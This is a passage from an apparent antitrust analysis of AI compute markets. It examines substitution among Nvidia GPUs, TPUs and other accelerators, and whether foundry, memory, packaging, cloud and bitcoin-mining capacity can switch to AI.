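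So far, the investigation has not led to binding rules for cloud infrastructure. The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving Microsoft and Amazon "strategic market status", which would let it regulate their conduct. On 31 March 2026 the CMA decided not to open investigations into that status for the time being, citing the companies' changes to data-transfer fees and to the connections between their clouds, according to Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026). In October the regulator acknowledged that the companies had cut their switching fees but wanted them to do more, as Stanciuc reported in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (2026). These measures concern customers moving between clouds and do not directly affect how many accelerators anyone can obtain.

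### Nvidia's chips and their rivals

Whether other accelerators restrain Nvidia depends on who is buying. The European Commission examined this question in *Case M.9424* (2019), its review of Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of data-centre networking equipment. Nvidia argued for a market covering all data-centre processors, including CPUs, reprogrammable chips and chips that companies design for themselves, such as Google's TPU. It said that other processors could do everything GPUs could, and that customers compared every option on price, performance and efficiency.

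All the customers who answered the Commission's question had bought Nvidia GPUs for every GPU-accelerated data centre they procured between 2017 and 2019. They were either closed to alternatives or considered only AMD's GPUs. Cloud companies reported that some of their customers specifically asked for GPUs and would not run certain jobs on anything else, possibly because they had tuned their software to CUDA, Nvidia's programming environment. The Commission defined a market for discrete data-centre GPUs (GPUs sold as separate devices), which excluded TPUs and other accelerators.

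On the supply side, Nvidia also argued that any company that makes gaming GPUs could easily supply data-centre ones, since both rest on the same basic architecture. The Commission accepted the point about architecture but still put the two in separate markets. A company moving from graphics chips to data-centre chips would have to overcome customers' attachment to CUDA. Nvidia's own licence terms also barred buyers from using its gaming GPUs in data centres.

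The decision is still the most detailed official treatment of the question, but its evidence is from 2019. The customers included universities and research centres, which had limited staff and needed one flexible machine for many kinds of scientific work. A frontier developer, by contrast, runs a few enormous jobs and can pay engineers to adapt them.

Porting, or adapting software to another chip, is easiest for the parts of a model written in general-purpose frameworks such as PyTorch, which support several kinds of accelerator. Beneath these frameworks, engineers may have to rewrite the routines tuned by hand for one chip and the code that divides the work among thousands of chips and combines their results. They then have to check that the model still learns as well as before, because small differences in arithmetic can spoil a long training run.

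Much of this cost is fixed, so a large buyer can bear it more easily. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer spends $2 billion a year on GPUs, that their price rises by 5 percent, and that a rival's chips would cost it 2 percent more to use than GPUs did before the rise. Switching would save it $60 million a year. If porting its software cost $90 million, it would recover that in a year and a half. A smaller company that spends $20 million a year would save $600,000 a year. Even if its simpler software cost only $6 million to port, recovering that would take ten years, and both kinds of chip would be obsolete by then.

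The large buyer might protect the small one if Nvidia had to charge everyone the same price. But a seller that negotiates with each customer separately can give the large developer a discount and raise the price for everyone else. In that case, an analyst should consider a narrower market for sales to customers who cannot afford to port their software to other chips.

Developers had begun using other chips before 2025. The CMA listed AI21, Anthropic and Midjourney among the outside users of TPUs, and Anthropic also used Amazon's Trainium. Stability AI, which makes image generators, said publicly that it chose Intel's Gaudi2 for its immediate availability, scalability and strong performance at a more economical price. In an internal document that the CMA obtained, Google described its TPUs as "offsetting demand for standard GPU accelerators". The document is useful evidence because Google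 wrote it to compare itself with other cloud companies, before it had any reason to argue about market definition.

The commitments became much larger in October 2025. Anthropic announced that it would expand its use of TPUs to as many as one million chips, while continuing to use Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs. OpenAI agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD GPUs, beginning in the second half of 2026. AMD also gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million of its shares if the companies met certain milestones, so the deal's terms went beyond the price of the chips.

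These deals show that the best-funded developers can run frontier work on several kinds of accelerator. They are weaker evidence that such developers would switch away from Nvidia if its prices rose 5 percent. Both developers were adding capacity rather than replacing it, and a company that cannot get enough GPUs will take TPUs as well, whatever GPUs cost. Inferring substitution from these deals also risks the cellophane fallacy if Nvidia already charges well above the competitive price.

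A developer that already runs its software on three kinds of chip has done most of the work needed to switch. It can place its next order with whichever supplier offers the best terms, if that supplier has chips available. For customers like this, a candidate market limited to GPUs is probably too narrow, and should include TPUs and Trainium from the start. For a university or a small company with years of CUDA code, the Commission's narrower market may still be right.

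Which chips count as alternatives also depends on the level of supply. In 2024, customers could use TPUs only through Google's cloud and Trainium only through Amazon's. Both chips were therefore alternatives for someone renting compute, but a cloud company that wanted accelerators for its own data centres could buy neither. In December 2025, however, Broadcom, Google's partner on the TPU, said that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of TPU systems. An analyst could therefore no longer exclude TPUs from a market for finished accelerators on the ground that nobody sells them.

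The European Commission considered GPUs again in 2024, when Nvidia bought Run:ai, whose software divides a pool of GPUs among many jobs. According to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*, the Commission examined discrete data-centre GPUs and this orchestration software as separate products. ICT Business reported in *EC Approved Acquisition of Run:ai by NVIDIA* that the Commission found Nvidia was "likely" dominant in a global market for the GPUs, but cleared the deal without conditions because Nvidia would have neither the technical ability nor the incentive to make its chips work badly with competing software.

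In *Nvidia / Run:ai* (2024), a coalition of civil society organisations warned that Nvidia would use Run:ai's software to build another barrier around its chips. This concerns demand substitution, because customers who manage their fleets with Nvidia's tools must also replace those tools to switch supplier.

### Training and inference

No authority seems to have needed to decide whether compute for training and compute for inference are separate markets. The CMA described accelerated computing as serving both. Treating them together is a sensible starting point for finished chips, because many buyers use the same GPUs for either task and may change the balance after delivery. Some chips are exceptions. Amazon has sold time on Trainium chips for training and on Inferentia chips for inference, and Microsoft said that its first accelerator, Maia 100, would power services such as its Copilot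 assistant.

Rented capacity is different because the buyer pays for chips in a particular arrangement. A developer planning a large training run cannot replace one big cluster with the same number of chips spread across small sites. A company that only answers users' requests could use either if the large cluster were not too expensive.

This asymmetry means that the market can depend on which product the analyst starts from. If the analyst starts from inference, customers might respond to a price rise by moving to large clusters, which would bring those clusters into the market. If the analyst starts from frontier training, customers would have nowhere else to go, so large clusters might form a market of their own. Both results can hold because they describe the choices of different groups of buyers. The analyst should ask afterwards, as a supply-side question, whether the owner of an inference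 fleet could reconnect it for training.

Contracts can show whether sellers treat the groups differently. The CMA found that cloud companies supplied developers at on-demand rates, under agreements that usually lasted one to three years, or through partnerships that gave the developer cheaper or preferential compute and the cloud company access to the developer's models. There is a case for separate markets if developers who train at large scale pay different prices from inference customers for the same chips and cannot get the cheaper terms. If the prices move together, one market is the better starting assumption.

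### Capacity that its owner uses

Google has used most of its TPUs for its own work, including training its Gemini models. Nvidia wanted the Commission to include such in-house chips in the 2019 market. There was some logic in this, because a cloud company that makes its own accelerators buys fewer from Nvidia, and being able to make more can help it bargain. This helps a developer much less if it has no chips of its own and cannot rent Google's.

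The Commission therefore asked customers whether they would rent computing power based on a cloud company's own accelerators if higher GPU prices made GPU clusters more expensive. A large majority said they would not, partly because of cost. Some European universities and research centres also cited their funding arrangements and a wish to keep their data away from cloud companies outside the European Economic Area (EEA). The Commission excluded cloud-based alternatives from the GPU market.

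It makes sense to begin with capacity that outsiders can buy or rent. Captive accelerators should be included if there is evidence that their owner would offer them to others when prices rose, since the owner is then a producer that might switch. Otherwise, they affect the market by reducing how much the owner buys. Including every captive chip from the start would assume the response that the analyst is supposed to test.

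Much capacity falls between fully captive and open to all. The CMA asked cloud companies what share of their accelerators served their own models, their partners' models, former partners' models and everything else. The split between their own and their partners' models varied among Amazon, Microsoft and Google. An accelerator serving a partner has an outside customer, so it belongs in the rental market, but other developers may be unable to rent it. Analysts should record this capacity separately, because counting it as captive would understate the size of the market and counting it as available would overstate developers' choice.

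A company that owns many accelerators may also rent them from others. Microsoft has rented accelerators from the specialists CoreWeave and Lambda Labs, and in 2023 it arranged to use Nvidia GPUs in Oracle's cloud to run the models behind its search engine. Owning many chips is therefore poor evidence that a company has any to spare.

### Where customers can buy

In 2019 the Commission found that the market for data-centre GPUs was worldwide. Most competitors, equipment makers and end customers who replied said that suppliers sold accelerators worldwide, wherever the supplier was based. Most of those who expressed a view also said that competitive conditions did not vary with the data centre's location. Chips are small and valuable, so shipping costs hardly matter.

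Export controls have since weakened this reasoning. The United States began restricting sales of advanced accelerators to China in October 2022 and has revised the rules several times. In December 2025, for example, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Where the rules forbid a sale, a change in price will not draw in customers or suppliers. The controls also restrict which Chinese designers can use TSMC, so they affect who can make accelerators as well as who can buy them.

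The Commission still described the GPU market as global in the Run:ai case, more than two years after the export controls began. That may be reasonable for European buyers, who can order from Nvidia or AMD much as before. A Chinese developer cannot buy some of Nvidia's products, and Huawei is one of its main alternatives. If the case concerns that developer, China is the better candidate market. If it concerns a developer in Europe or America, Huawei's sales inside China should be left out when calculating Nvidia's share, unless Huawei could also win customers outside China. Licences can depend on the exact chip and buyer, so the analyst has to check the rules that applied on the dates under investigation.

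The area to start from is different for cloud rental. The CMA used the UK and the EEA together for its cloud markets, and found that customers consider where data centres are and any requirements about where their data may go. EU privacy law allows companies to send personal data outside Europe if they meet certain conditions. Some customers set stricter limits for themselves, as the universities did in 2019.

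These limits probably matter more for inference than for training. A hospital that sends patients' records to a model with every request may accept only data centres in Europe. A foreign cloud company could serve it by opening one there, unless the hospital also objected to foreign ownership. A developer training a model can copy its data once to wherever it finds enough accelerators and power, if restrictions on the data allow it. The candidate market for the hospital's inference could therefore be European, while a European developer looking for a training cluster might reasonably consider offers from several continents.

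Renting can also reach customers that chip sales cannot. A developer in a country that may not import an accelerator might still rent one in a data centre abroad, unless the law also restricts remote access. An analyst who treated chips and rented time as one product could exclude that developer from a market where it already buys.

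## Whether chip, memory and packaging plants can switch to AI accelerators

The best examples of switchable capacity in the AI industry are in manufacturing. TSMC makes phone processors and accelerator dies in the same factories, and the companies that make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) also make the ordinary memory in laptops and servers. Both TSMC and the memory makers have moved capacity towards AI as demand rose, and the memory makers have since moved some of it back. But a company can't sell an accelerator that is missing a part, so an analyst has to ask the five questions about each stage of production separately.

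### Leading-edge wafers

A foundry uses the same machines, and largely the same sequence of steps, for every chip it makes on a given process, such as 5-nanometre or 3-nanometre. A smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area. Each chip design has its own set of masks, plates that carry the circuit's layout, which lithography machines use to print the circuit on the wafer layer by layer. With a different set of masks, a line that printed phone processors last week can print server processors or accelerator dies.

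C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that users of the company's 3-nanometre lines include makers of phones, cars, connected devices and AI chips. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst asked about the outlook for ordinary processors and accelerators. Wei gave no numbers, but said that they all use the same leading-edge technology and that TSMC works with its customers to allocate wafers among them.

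A company can turn reallocated wafers into accelerators only if it has a chip design for that particular process and a set of masks, which costs tens of millions of dollars for a leading-edge chip. It must also qualify the chip by testing early samples for speed, power use and reliability, and then get a place in the foundry's queue. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon have already done most of this for their current chips, so they can use extra wafers immediately.

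An accelerator with an existing design takes roughly four months at minimum from order to finished chip, because Epoch AI estimates that the logic dies are made about 16 weeks before it ships. A leading-edge wafer spends about three months in the factory, so if the 16 weeks start only when the wafer comes out, the total is nearer seven months. Waiting for a production slot can add much more.

Large companies work on several generations of accelerator at once, so the time between releases, which the OECD puts at typically one or two years, is shorter than the time needed to develop each one. An experienced team probably needs two to three years for its first accelerator, including about a year at the end for samples, tests and corrections. Wei gives a higher figure, saying that a customer needs about five years to learn a foundry's technology, try it on test chips, prepare capacity and increase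 production. Wei has an interest in persuading customers that leaving TSMC is slow, and a design for an existing production line might not need all five years, but even half that time is far too long for supply-side substitution.

The foundry also gives up many phone chips for each accelerator, because accelerator dies are much larger. A standard wafer has room for about 640 phone processors of 100 square millimetres, or 65 accelerator dies of 800 square millimetres, which is close to the largest size a lithography machine can print in one piece. Large dies are also more likely to contain a defect. At an invented but plausible rate of one defect per ten square centimetres, about 579 of the phone processors would work, against 29 of the accelerator dies. Designers narrow this gap by building in spare circuits so that they can sell many imperfect dies, but the foundry still gives up at least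 about ten phone processors per accelerator. Switchable capacity is therefore better measured in wafers than in chips.

TSMC's revenue gives a rough idea of how much capacity has moved from phone chips to high-performance computing, the category that includes accelerators and server processors. Computing rose from 61 percent of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 66 percent in the second, while phones fell from 26 to 22 percent. In dollars, computing gained about $4.6 billion and phones lost about $0.5 billion. Even if all the capacity behind the lost phone sales went to computing, it would explain only about a tenth of the increase. Most of the growth must have come from other sources, such as new capacity, higher output from existing lines and higher prices.

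TSMC also moves capacity between processes. It is converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre work in Taiwan and shares capacity among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines. These measures have not been enough, and in July Wei described the gap between demand and supply as very big. The company is therefore building more 3-nanometre factories, the first of which is due to start volume production in Taiwan in the first half of 2027. 张's account of TSMC's third-quarter call, *台积电法说会*, lists another Taiwanese factory due in the first half of 2028. Wei says a factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, so this expansion is too slow to count as switching.

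### Ordinary memory and HBM

HBM is a form of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers. Manufacturers print the memory cells in much the same way for HBM and ordinary DRAM, so they can move wafers from one to the other. But HBM dies have their own layout, with room for thousands of vertical connections. The manufacturer etches holes through the silicon, fills them with metal, thins the wafer by grinding and stacks 8, 12 or 16 dies on top of a base die. These steps require etching, thinning, bonding and testing equipment that an ordinary DRAM line lacks or has too little of. The whole process takes about half a year, and one bad die can ruin a stack.

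The base die in HBM4, the newest generation, is a logic chip. Wei's list of 3-nanometre products included HBM base dies, so some HBM competes for the same wafers as the accelerators it will be packaged with.

The OECD reports that ordinary DRAM follows industry standards, whereas manufacturers have customised some HBM for buyers such as Nvidia. A manufacturer therefore has to satisfy the accelerator's designer before it can sell a new kind of HBM for that accelerator. Samsung announced a 12-layer stack in February 2024, but reports that it had passed Nvidia's tests did not appear until September 2025. The process took about a year and a half even though Samsung had the money, the factories and decades of experience with DRAM, so judging Samsung by its machinery alone would have greatly overstated how soon it could compete.

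Micron has estimated that HBM also takes about three times as many wafers as the same amount of DDR5, the current standard for ordinary server memory. A manufacturer that moved 10 percent of its DRAM wafers to HBM would therefore make 10 percent less ordinary memory and gain HBM equal to only about 3 percent of its former output.

Memory was in serious shortage by late 2025 because manufacturers had put much of their new capacity into HBM while AI data centres were also buying more ordinary DRAM. Samsung reportedly raised the price of a 32-gigabyte DDR5 module from $149 in September to $239 in November. In December, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand. *SK Hynix's HBM paradox* (Li, 2026) reported that AI spending was still raising the prices of ordinary DRAM, flash memory and data-centre storage drives in July 2026. That month Wei joked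 about envying a memory company's 86 percent gross margin. Moving wafers to HBM made the shortage worse, though data centres' demand for ordinary memory would have pushed up prices anyway.

High prices then drew capacity back to ordinary memory. SK Hynix, the leading HBM maker, was slowing its conversion of production lines to HBM4 and giving more capacity to ordinary DRAM, according to South Korean reports described in *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push* (Chiang, 2026). In July, Samsung and SK Hynix were reportedly using their flexible capacity for DDR5 and other ordinary memory while still making the HBM they had promised to customers. *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels* (Wang, 2026) linked this choice to DDR5 margins, which were approaching those on HBM. SK Hynix also had reason to reconsider because its focus on HBM had slowed its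 expansion in ordinary DRAM, leaving Samsung and Micron to gain more from the price rises (Han, 2026, *DRAM price surge lifts Samsung and Micron as SK Hynix loses share*).

The incentive soon began to change again. *메모리 반도체 3사, 'HBM4 수율' 경쟁 점화…하반기 수익 판가름* (권, 2026) reported in late July that price rises for ordinary DRAM were slowing and that all three manufacturers were trying to raise HBM4 yields to earn its higher margins. By September, Samsung was considering paying another company to make DDR5 so that it could make more HBM itself, according to *Samsung may outsource DDR5 production to make more expensive HBM* (Farooqui, 2026).

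This is much better evidence of switching than the court had in *Telex*. Manufacturers changed their plans within months, apparently because relative margins had changed. All three main HBM makers can switch, whereas only one competing tinplate supplier had swing lines. When two products earn nearly the same margin, even a small price rise for one should attract any capacity that is really flexible.

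The same evidence suggests that ordinary DRAM capacity is not a reliable reserve for AI. In the summer of 2026, manufacturers were moving flexible capacity away from HBM even though accelerator makers were still short of parts. AI demand had raised the prices of both products, and manufacturers allocate capacity according to the difference between those prices.

### Advanced packaging

TSMC's CoWoS process places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring, and mounts the assembly on a substrate. Most packaging plants do simpler work, such as enclosing single chips for cars and household appliances, and would need new equipment to do this. The leading independent packagers include ASE and Amkor, but the OECD observes that TSMC, Samsung and Intel have built their own capacity to package advanced chips and want to outsource less of this work.

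AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives an estimate of 130,000 wafers a month for CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026 and a planned 260,000 by 2028. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports market talk of at least 200,000 a month for 2027. If these figures are right, capacity will grow by more than half in 2027 and by up to 30 percent in 2028.

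The number of packages will grow more slowly than the number of wafers, because each package is getting larger. TSMC already makes packages five times the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once, and is developing versions nine and fourteen times that area. Going by area alone, a wafer yields five-ninths as many nine-times packages as five-times ones, so doubling the number of wafers would produce only 11 percent more packages. Each would hold more logic and memory, so total computing power could still grow quickly. However, larger chips and extra HBM reduce the hourly output of packaging machines and lengthen testing, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026).

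In July, Chen put the delivery time for packaging equipment at seven to nine months at least, and in October HardverFokusz.hu put it at six to eight months. A company with room in an existing building could perhaps add capacity within a year, but a new plant takes three years to reach full output.

TSMC is considering a price rise of about 20 percent for CoWoS, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. If customers stayed despite the increase, that would suggest they have few good alternatives. But it would be an imperfect version of the hypothetical monopolist test, because TSMC's costs may also be rising as packages grow, and during a shortage customers may stay only because every other packager is full.

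Intel offers the main alternative, EMIB, which connects dies through small silicon bridges in the substrate. When analysts asked Wei in July whether EMIB threatened TSMC, he welcomed it, saying that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth. His answer is believable because a customer that finds packaging elsewhere can buy more TSMC wafers, and packaging brought in only slightly more than 10 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2025, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

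Independent packagers are expanding too, as Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. Outsiders therefore have a better chance in packaging than in making leading-edge wafers. But a designer usually can't move a chip designed for CoWoS to Intel's EMIB without redesigning the package, and sometimes the dies, and then qualifying the product again. EMIB is therefore more likely to help with the next generation of accelerators than with the shortage of current ones.

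### Older plants and other foundries

Some older chip plants have spare capacity. Wei said in July that demand for older processes was weak outside a few products, such as power-management chips and image sensors. These plants cannot make competitive accelerators because they lack ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, and converting a plant would also require replacing most of its other equipment. TSMC is closing two plants that use small, older wafers and will reuse only their floor space for leading-edge work.

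Samsung and Intel have suitable machines. Samsung also makes HBM and does advanced packaging, so it could in principle supply every major part of an accelerator. It has built its leading-edge foundry business partly around custom chips for large technology companies, and SemiAnalysis reported that it already has orders from Tesla and Nvidia's supply chain. According to the OECD, Intel has reportedly begun large-scale production on its most advanced process in the United States, after years of struggling to keep up. Intel also needs leading-edge capacity for its own processors.

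Engineers lay out a chip using software and rules specific to one foundry's process, so an accelerator designer cannot send Samsung or Intel the files it sent TSMC. To move, it has to redo much of the layout, pay for new masks and qualify the chip again, which probably takes one to two years. This helps explain why 99 percent of the world's AI accelerators used TSMC's technology in 2024, according to TSMC. The accelerator shortage was well under way by then, and Samsung and Intel had a strong incentive to take that business but had not yet managed it. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's shortages were sending more work to other foundries and packagers by July 2026, so the 2024 figure may now be too high.

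Export controls prevent SMIC, China's largest foundry, from buying extreme-ultraviolet machines. It prints fine circuits with older machines by exposing some layers several times, which is slower and spoils more chips. It has made both phone processors and accelerators for Huawei this way, so capacity within China does switch between the two. American and European developers are unlikely to get accelerators from those lines, so the lines are unlikely to restrain prices outside China.

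Switching is much harder for a company without a leading-edge factory. *Compute and Antitrust* (Belfield 2023) put the cost of one at around $10 billion. TSMC's latest $100 billion commitment to Arizona will probably pay for four or more plants, some of them for packaging, which suggests an average of up to $25 billion each. Part of Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip-making project, could end up as extra capacity for TSMC, the market leader, rather than as a new competitor. Wei has said that TSMC is discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, and insisted that TSMC would have to operate any shared factory.

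### How far reallocation restrains suppliers

The case for a wide market is strongest for leading-edge wafers, because TSMC already reallocates them routinely. It has the machines, staff and customers, and needs only to change the masks and the schedule. This reallocation can benefit a challenger to Nvidia. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, has received more 3-nanometre capacity after sending more AI chip designs to production. Reallocation takes several months, but a developer may need as long to adapt its software to a different chip, so reallocation could still be fast enough under the European comparison.

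This is a good reason to put phone, server and accelerator wafers in one market for leading-edge foundry services, but it gives little reason to think that anyone restrains TSMC. In the paper example, competing mills switched to art paper. Here, the company that would switch already makes nearly all accelerator wafers, so the switch would add no competitor. The wider definition also hardly changes TSMC's position. The OECD cites an estimate for 2024 that gives TSMC 90 percent of contracts for the most advanced chips, compared with 99 percent of accelerators. Its share falls to a little over 60 percent only if the market covers contracts for every kind of chip, including those from plants that could never make an accelerator.

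Price also has less influence on TSMC's choices than the argument assumes. Wei said in April that the company does not play favourites, and in July that it would not suddenly multiply its prices, because its customers could not survive that. TSMC plans capacity by judging customers' forecasts, which tend to be too optimistic when added together. It also checks that customers' data centres are progressing, so that its chips will not sit in storage. A newcomer with no record and no data centre would so probably find it hard to get many wafers. Nvidia and Apple still dominate TSMC's advanced capacity. Supply-chain sources quoted in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) thought the company was becoming more explicit about its bargaining power.

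Similarly, a forecast fall in Nvidia's share of packaging capacity does not necessarily mean more rival accelerators or less capacity for Nvidia. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD to use more CoWoS capacity in 2027 and Nvidia's share to fall. But Morgan Stanley attributes AMD's gain to demand for processors that support AI agents, which are not necessarily accelerators. Nvidia could also lose share and still get more capacity. Using invented shares, if Nvidia's fell from 60 to 50 percent while the total grew from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers a month, its allocation would rise from 78,000 to 100,000.

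Even a willing foundry can raise the output of accelerators only as far as the scarcest part allows. Suppose each accelerator needs two logic dies, eight HBM stacks and one advanced package. Monthly output is the smallest of three numbers: dies divided by two, stacks divided by eight, and packages. With 200,000 dies, 720,000 stacks and room to package 85,000 accelerators, the industry can make 85,000. If TSMC moves enough wafers from phones to produce 20 percent more dies, output stays at 85,000. If packaging capacity then grows by 20 percent, output rises by only 6 percent, to 90,000, because there is only enough HBM for that many. Stocks of finished parts can relieve a shortage only temporarily.

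The scarcest part also changes over time. In January 2026 TSMC's managers called its wafers the main bottleneck for AI, but by July Wei was describing packaging as a limit on customers' growth. An estimate of switchable capacity therefore needs figures for chips, memory and packaging from the same stated date.

Reallocation also takes supply from other buyers, a loss that American officials warn about in their footnote on repositioning. The memory shortage made phones and computers more expensive and, according to Wei, weakened demand for cheaper devices, which may have freed some wafers for AI. Taking wafers from server processors could even hinder AI developers, because data centres that run AI agents also need more of those processors.

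The table applies the five questions to each stage. The times are estimates, and they assume that the manufacturer can get the other parts.

| Stage | Who can switch? | At what cost? | How fast? | With what incentive? | Is the capacity free? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers, existing design | Mainly TSMC | Low | Four to seven months, plus any queue | Moderate, since TSMC does not allocate by price alone | Very little | One market for leading-edge wafers, with TSMC still dominant |
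| Ordinary DRAM to HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Moderate to high, depending on stacking equipment | About half a year for an approved product, otherwise a year or more | Varies with relative margins | Only what customers have not reserved | Partial substitution, best counted firm by firm |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Intel and some independent packagers | High | About a year in an existing building, three years for a new plant | Strong | Almost none | Expansion or entry |
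| Samsung and Intel foundries | Both | High, because the designer must redo the layout | One to two years for a transferred design | Strong | Some, after their own needs | Potential competitors, except for chips they already make |
| SMIC | SMIC, for Chinese designers | Low for existing designs, but with poorer yields | Months for existing designs | Strong | Limited | Relevant within China |
| Older plants | None | Close to that of a new plant | Years | Strong where plant is idle | Often | Outside the market |

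If Nvidia raises the price of a finished accelerator, none of these manufacturers can respond alone, because a foundry has no accelerator of its own to sell. The response has to come from a chip designer. Apple has a large allocation of TSMC's best wafers, but it would also need a suitable accelerator design, HBM and packaging to compete with Nvidia. AMD, Google and Amazon already have designs, so they could respond much sooner if TSMC supplied the wafers and they could get HBM and packaging.

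## Whether data centres and cloud fleets can switch to frontier training

An accelerator is useful only once a data centre can supply it with electricity, cooling and a network. Much existing capacity appears able to do this. Cloud companies have halls full of ordinary servers, bitcoin miners have large electricity supplies, and millions of installed accelerators are already used much of the time to answer users' requests. Converting a server hall or a mine would still require buying accelerators, which an inference fleet already has.

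### Ordinary cloud halls

A rack of ordinary servers typically uses 5 to 15 kilowatts, and fans can cool it. AI racks use far more power. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* equates a 50-megawatt cluster with about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, which works out at roughly 2 kilowatts per GPU, or 150 kilowatts for a rack of 72. A cloud hall with 10 megawatts of power could run 1,000 racks at 10 kilowatts each, but only about 67 of these AI racks, with 4,800 GPUs, which would leave most of the floor empty.

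Air can't carry 150 kilowatts of heat away from one rack, so the operator has to pipe liquid to the chips and install pumps and heat exchangers. The racks also need heavier power cables, and the operator may have to strengthen the floor, because a full rack weighs more than a tonne. A training cluster also needs network switches and thousands of optical cables between the racks.

Some equipment is easier to fit into existing data centres. Amazon designed its Trainium2 servers for air cooling, and Microsoft built a cabinet called a "sidekick" that cools the adjacent rack of Maia accelerators, so that it could use them in existing halls. But Meta demolished a partly built data centre in Texas because the old design could not supply enough power per rack. Meta would probably have kept the building if a refit had been quick and cheap.

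A cloud hall already has backup power and good fibre connections, so refitting it should cost less than converting a bitcoin mine, which one mining executive puts at $10 million to $12 million per megawatt. The work probably takes six months to a year once the equipment is available. The accelerators are extra and usually cost more than the refit.

An existing data hall is attractive mainly because it already has a grid connection. In 2024 Dominion Energy, which supplies northern Virginia's very large cluster of data centres, warned that a big new data centre might wait up to seven years for power. Refitting a hall for frontier training avoids that wait, but the operator must first move the hall's existing customers elsewhere or give up their business.

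Refitting is therefore too slow and expensive to count as supply-side substitution. It is better treated as expansion, mostly by companies such as Amazon and Microsoft that already rent out accelerators.

### Bitcoin mines

Bitcoin miners run halls of machines that earn bitcoin by competing to solve a calculation. Their chips can do only that calculation, so they are useless for AI. A miner that converts its site to AI can keep the land, the grid connection, the substation and sometimes the fibre. It usually has to add backup power, which a mine can do without because it loses little by shutting down for an hour. It also needs a much better network and liquid cooling. Miners are gutting air-cooled halls to install the plumbing for this cooling, according to insights4vc in *Bitcoin Mining's AI Pivot*.

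A cryptocurrency mine costs $300,000 to $800,000 per megawatt to set up, excluding the mining machines, according to cryptonewz (2025). Matt Schultz, chief executive of the mining company CleanSpark, put the figure for an AI data centre at $10 million to $12 million per megawatt. At that rate, a 100-megawatt conversion would cost at least $1 billion. Filling it with 48,000 GPUs would cost another $2.4 billion, at a hypothetical price of $50,000 per GPU including its share of the servers. Schultz also said that staffing rises from about one person per 10 megawatts to eight.

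Bitfarms, another miner, announced in November 2025 that it would convert an 18-megawatt site in Washington State. It signed a $128 million supply agreement for the project, according to Enki AI's *Core Scientific AI Pivot, $1.2 B Core Weave Deal*. That is about $7 million per megawatt, though the agreement may not cover every cost.

Conversions can take less than a year, cryptonewz reports, but larger ones take longer. According to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the miner TeraWulf disclosed in July 2026 that it had leased about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus for 20 years, with delivery spread across 2027 and 2028. The first part could arrive within six months of the disclosure, but the last could take almost two and a half years.

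Live in the Future's *Bitcoin Miners Own 8.8 GW of US Power Infrastructure* names Anthropic as the tenant and puts the lease at $19 billion. It calculates that the lease brings in about $2.37 million per megawatt a year, compared with $797,000 from mining. Using Schultz's costs, the extra revenue would take six or seven years to cover the extra investment, even before running costs, which helps explain why miners want such long leases. A 5 percent rise in rent would add only about $120,000 per megawatt a year, and anyone is unlikely to spend $10 million for that.

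Bitcoin miners have nevertheless had a strong incentive to switch to AI, because AI rents are high and the price of bitcoin fell from about $124,000 to around $70,000. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2026) estimates that publicly traded miners cut their bitcoin computing by 15 percent in the first half of 2026 and redirected much of the power to AI. The whole bitcoin network shrank by 10 percent over the same period, so low bitcoin prices probably explain part of the cut. Among miners that reported comparable figures, revenue from AI and other high-performance computing rose 52 percent between the first and second quarters.

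The total potential is large but uncertain. Live in the Future puts US miners' power capacity at 8.8 gigawatts. But not every mine would suit AI and not every miner could afford the conversion, as CARNM's *data center developers are zeroing in on a new target* points out. Some sites are too small or too far from good fibre.

A miner that converts its site usually leases it to another company. TeraWulf will supply a building and power, and Anthropic will decide what to run there, so the conversion gives more capacity to a company that already leads in frontier training. Other miners could lease to newcomers, but delivery takes one to two and a half years. That is too slow for them to count as substitutes, so they are potential competitors in supplying data-centre space.

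### Why large training runs need a fast network

During pretraining, a developer shows the model a batch of examples, calculates how to adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output), adjusts them, and repeats this many thousands of times. In a large run, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The groups have to combine their results at every step so that every copy changes in the same way, and groups that finish early wait for the slowest.

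Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and the adjustment to each takes two bytes, so each group has two terabytes of results to combine. A cluster that shares this traffic among 1,000 links, each carrying 50 gigabytes a second, completes the exchange in about 0.04 seconds. If the developer instead splits the run between two sites joined by only one such link, the exchange takes 40 seconds. If the computing takes 10 seconds a step, the chips are then idle 80 percent of the time.

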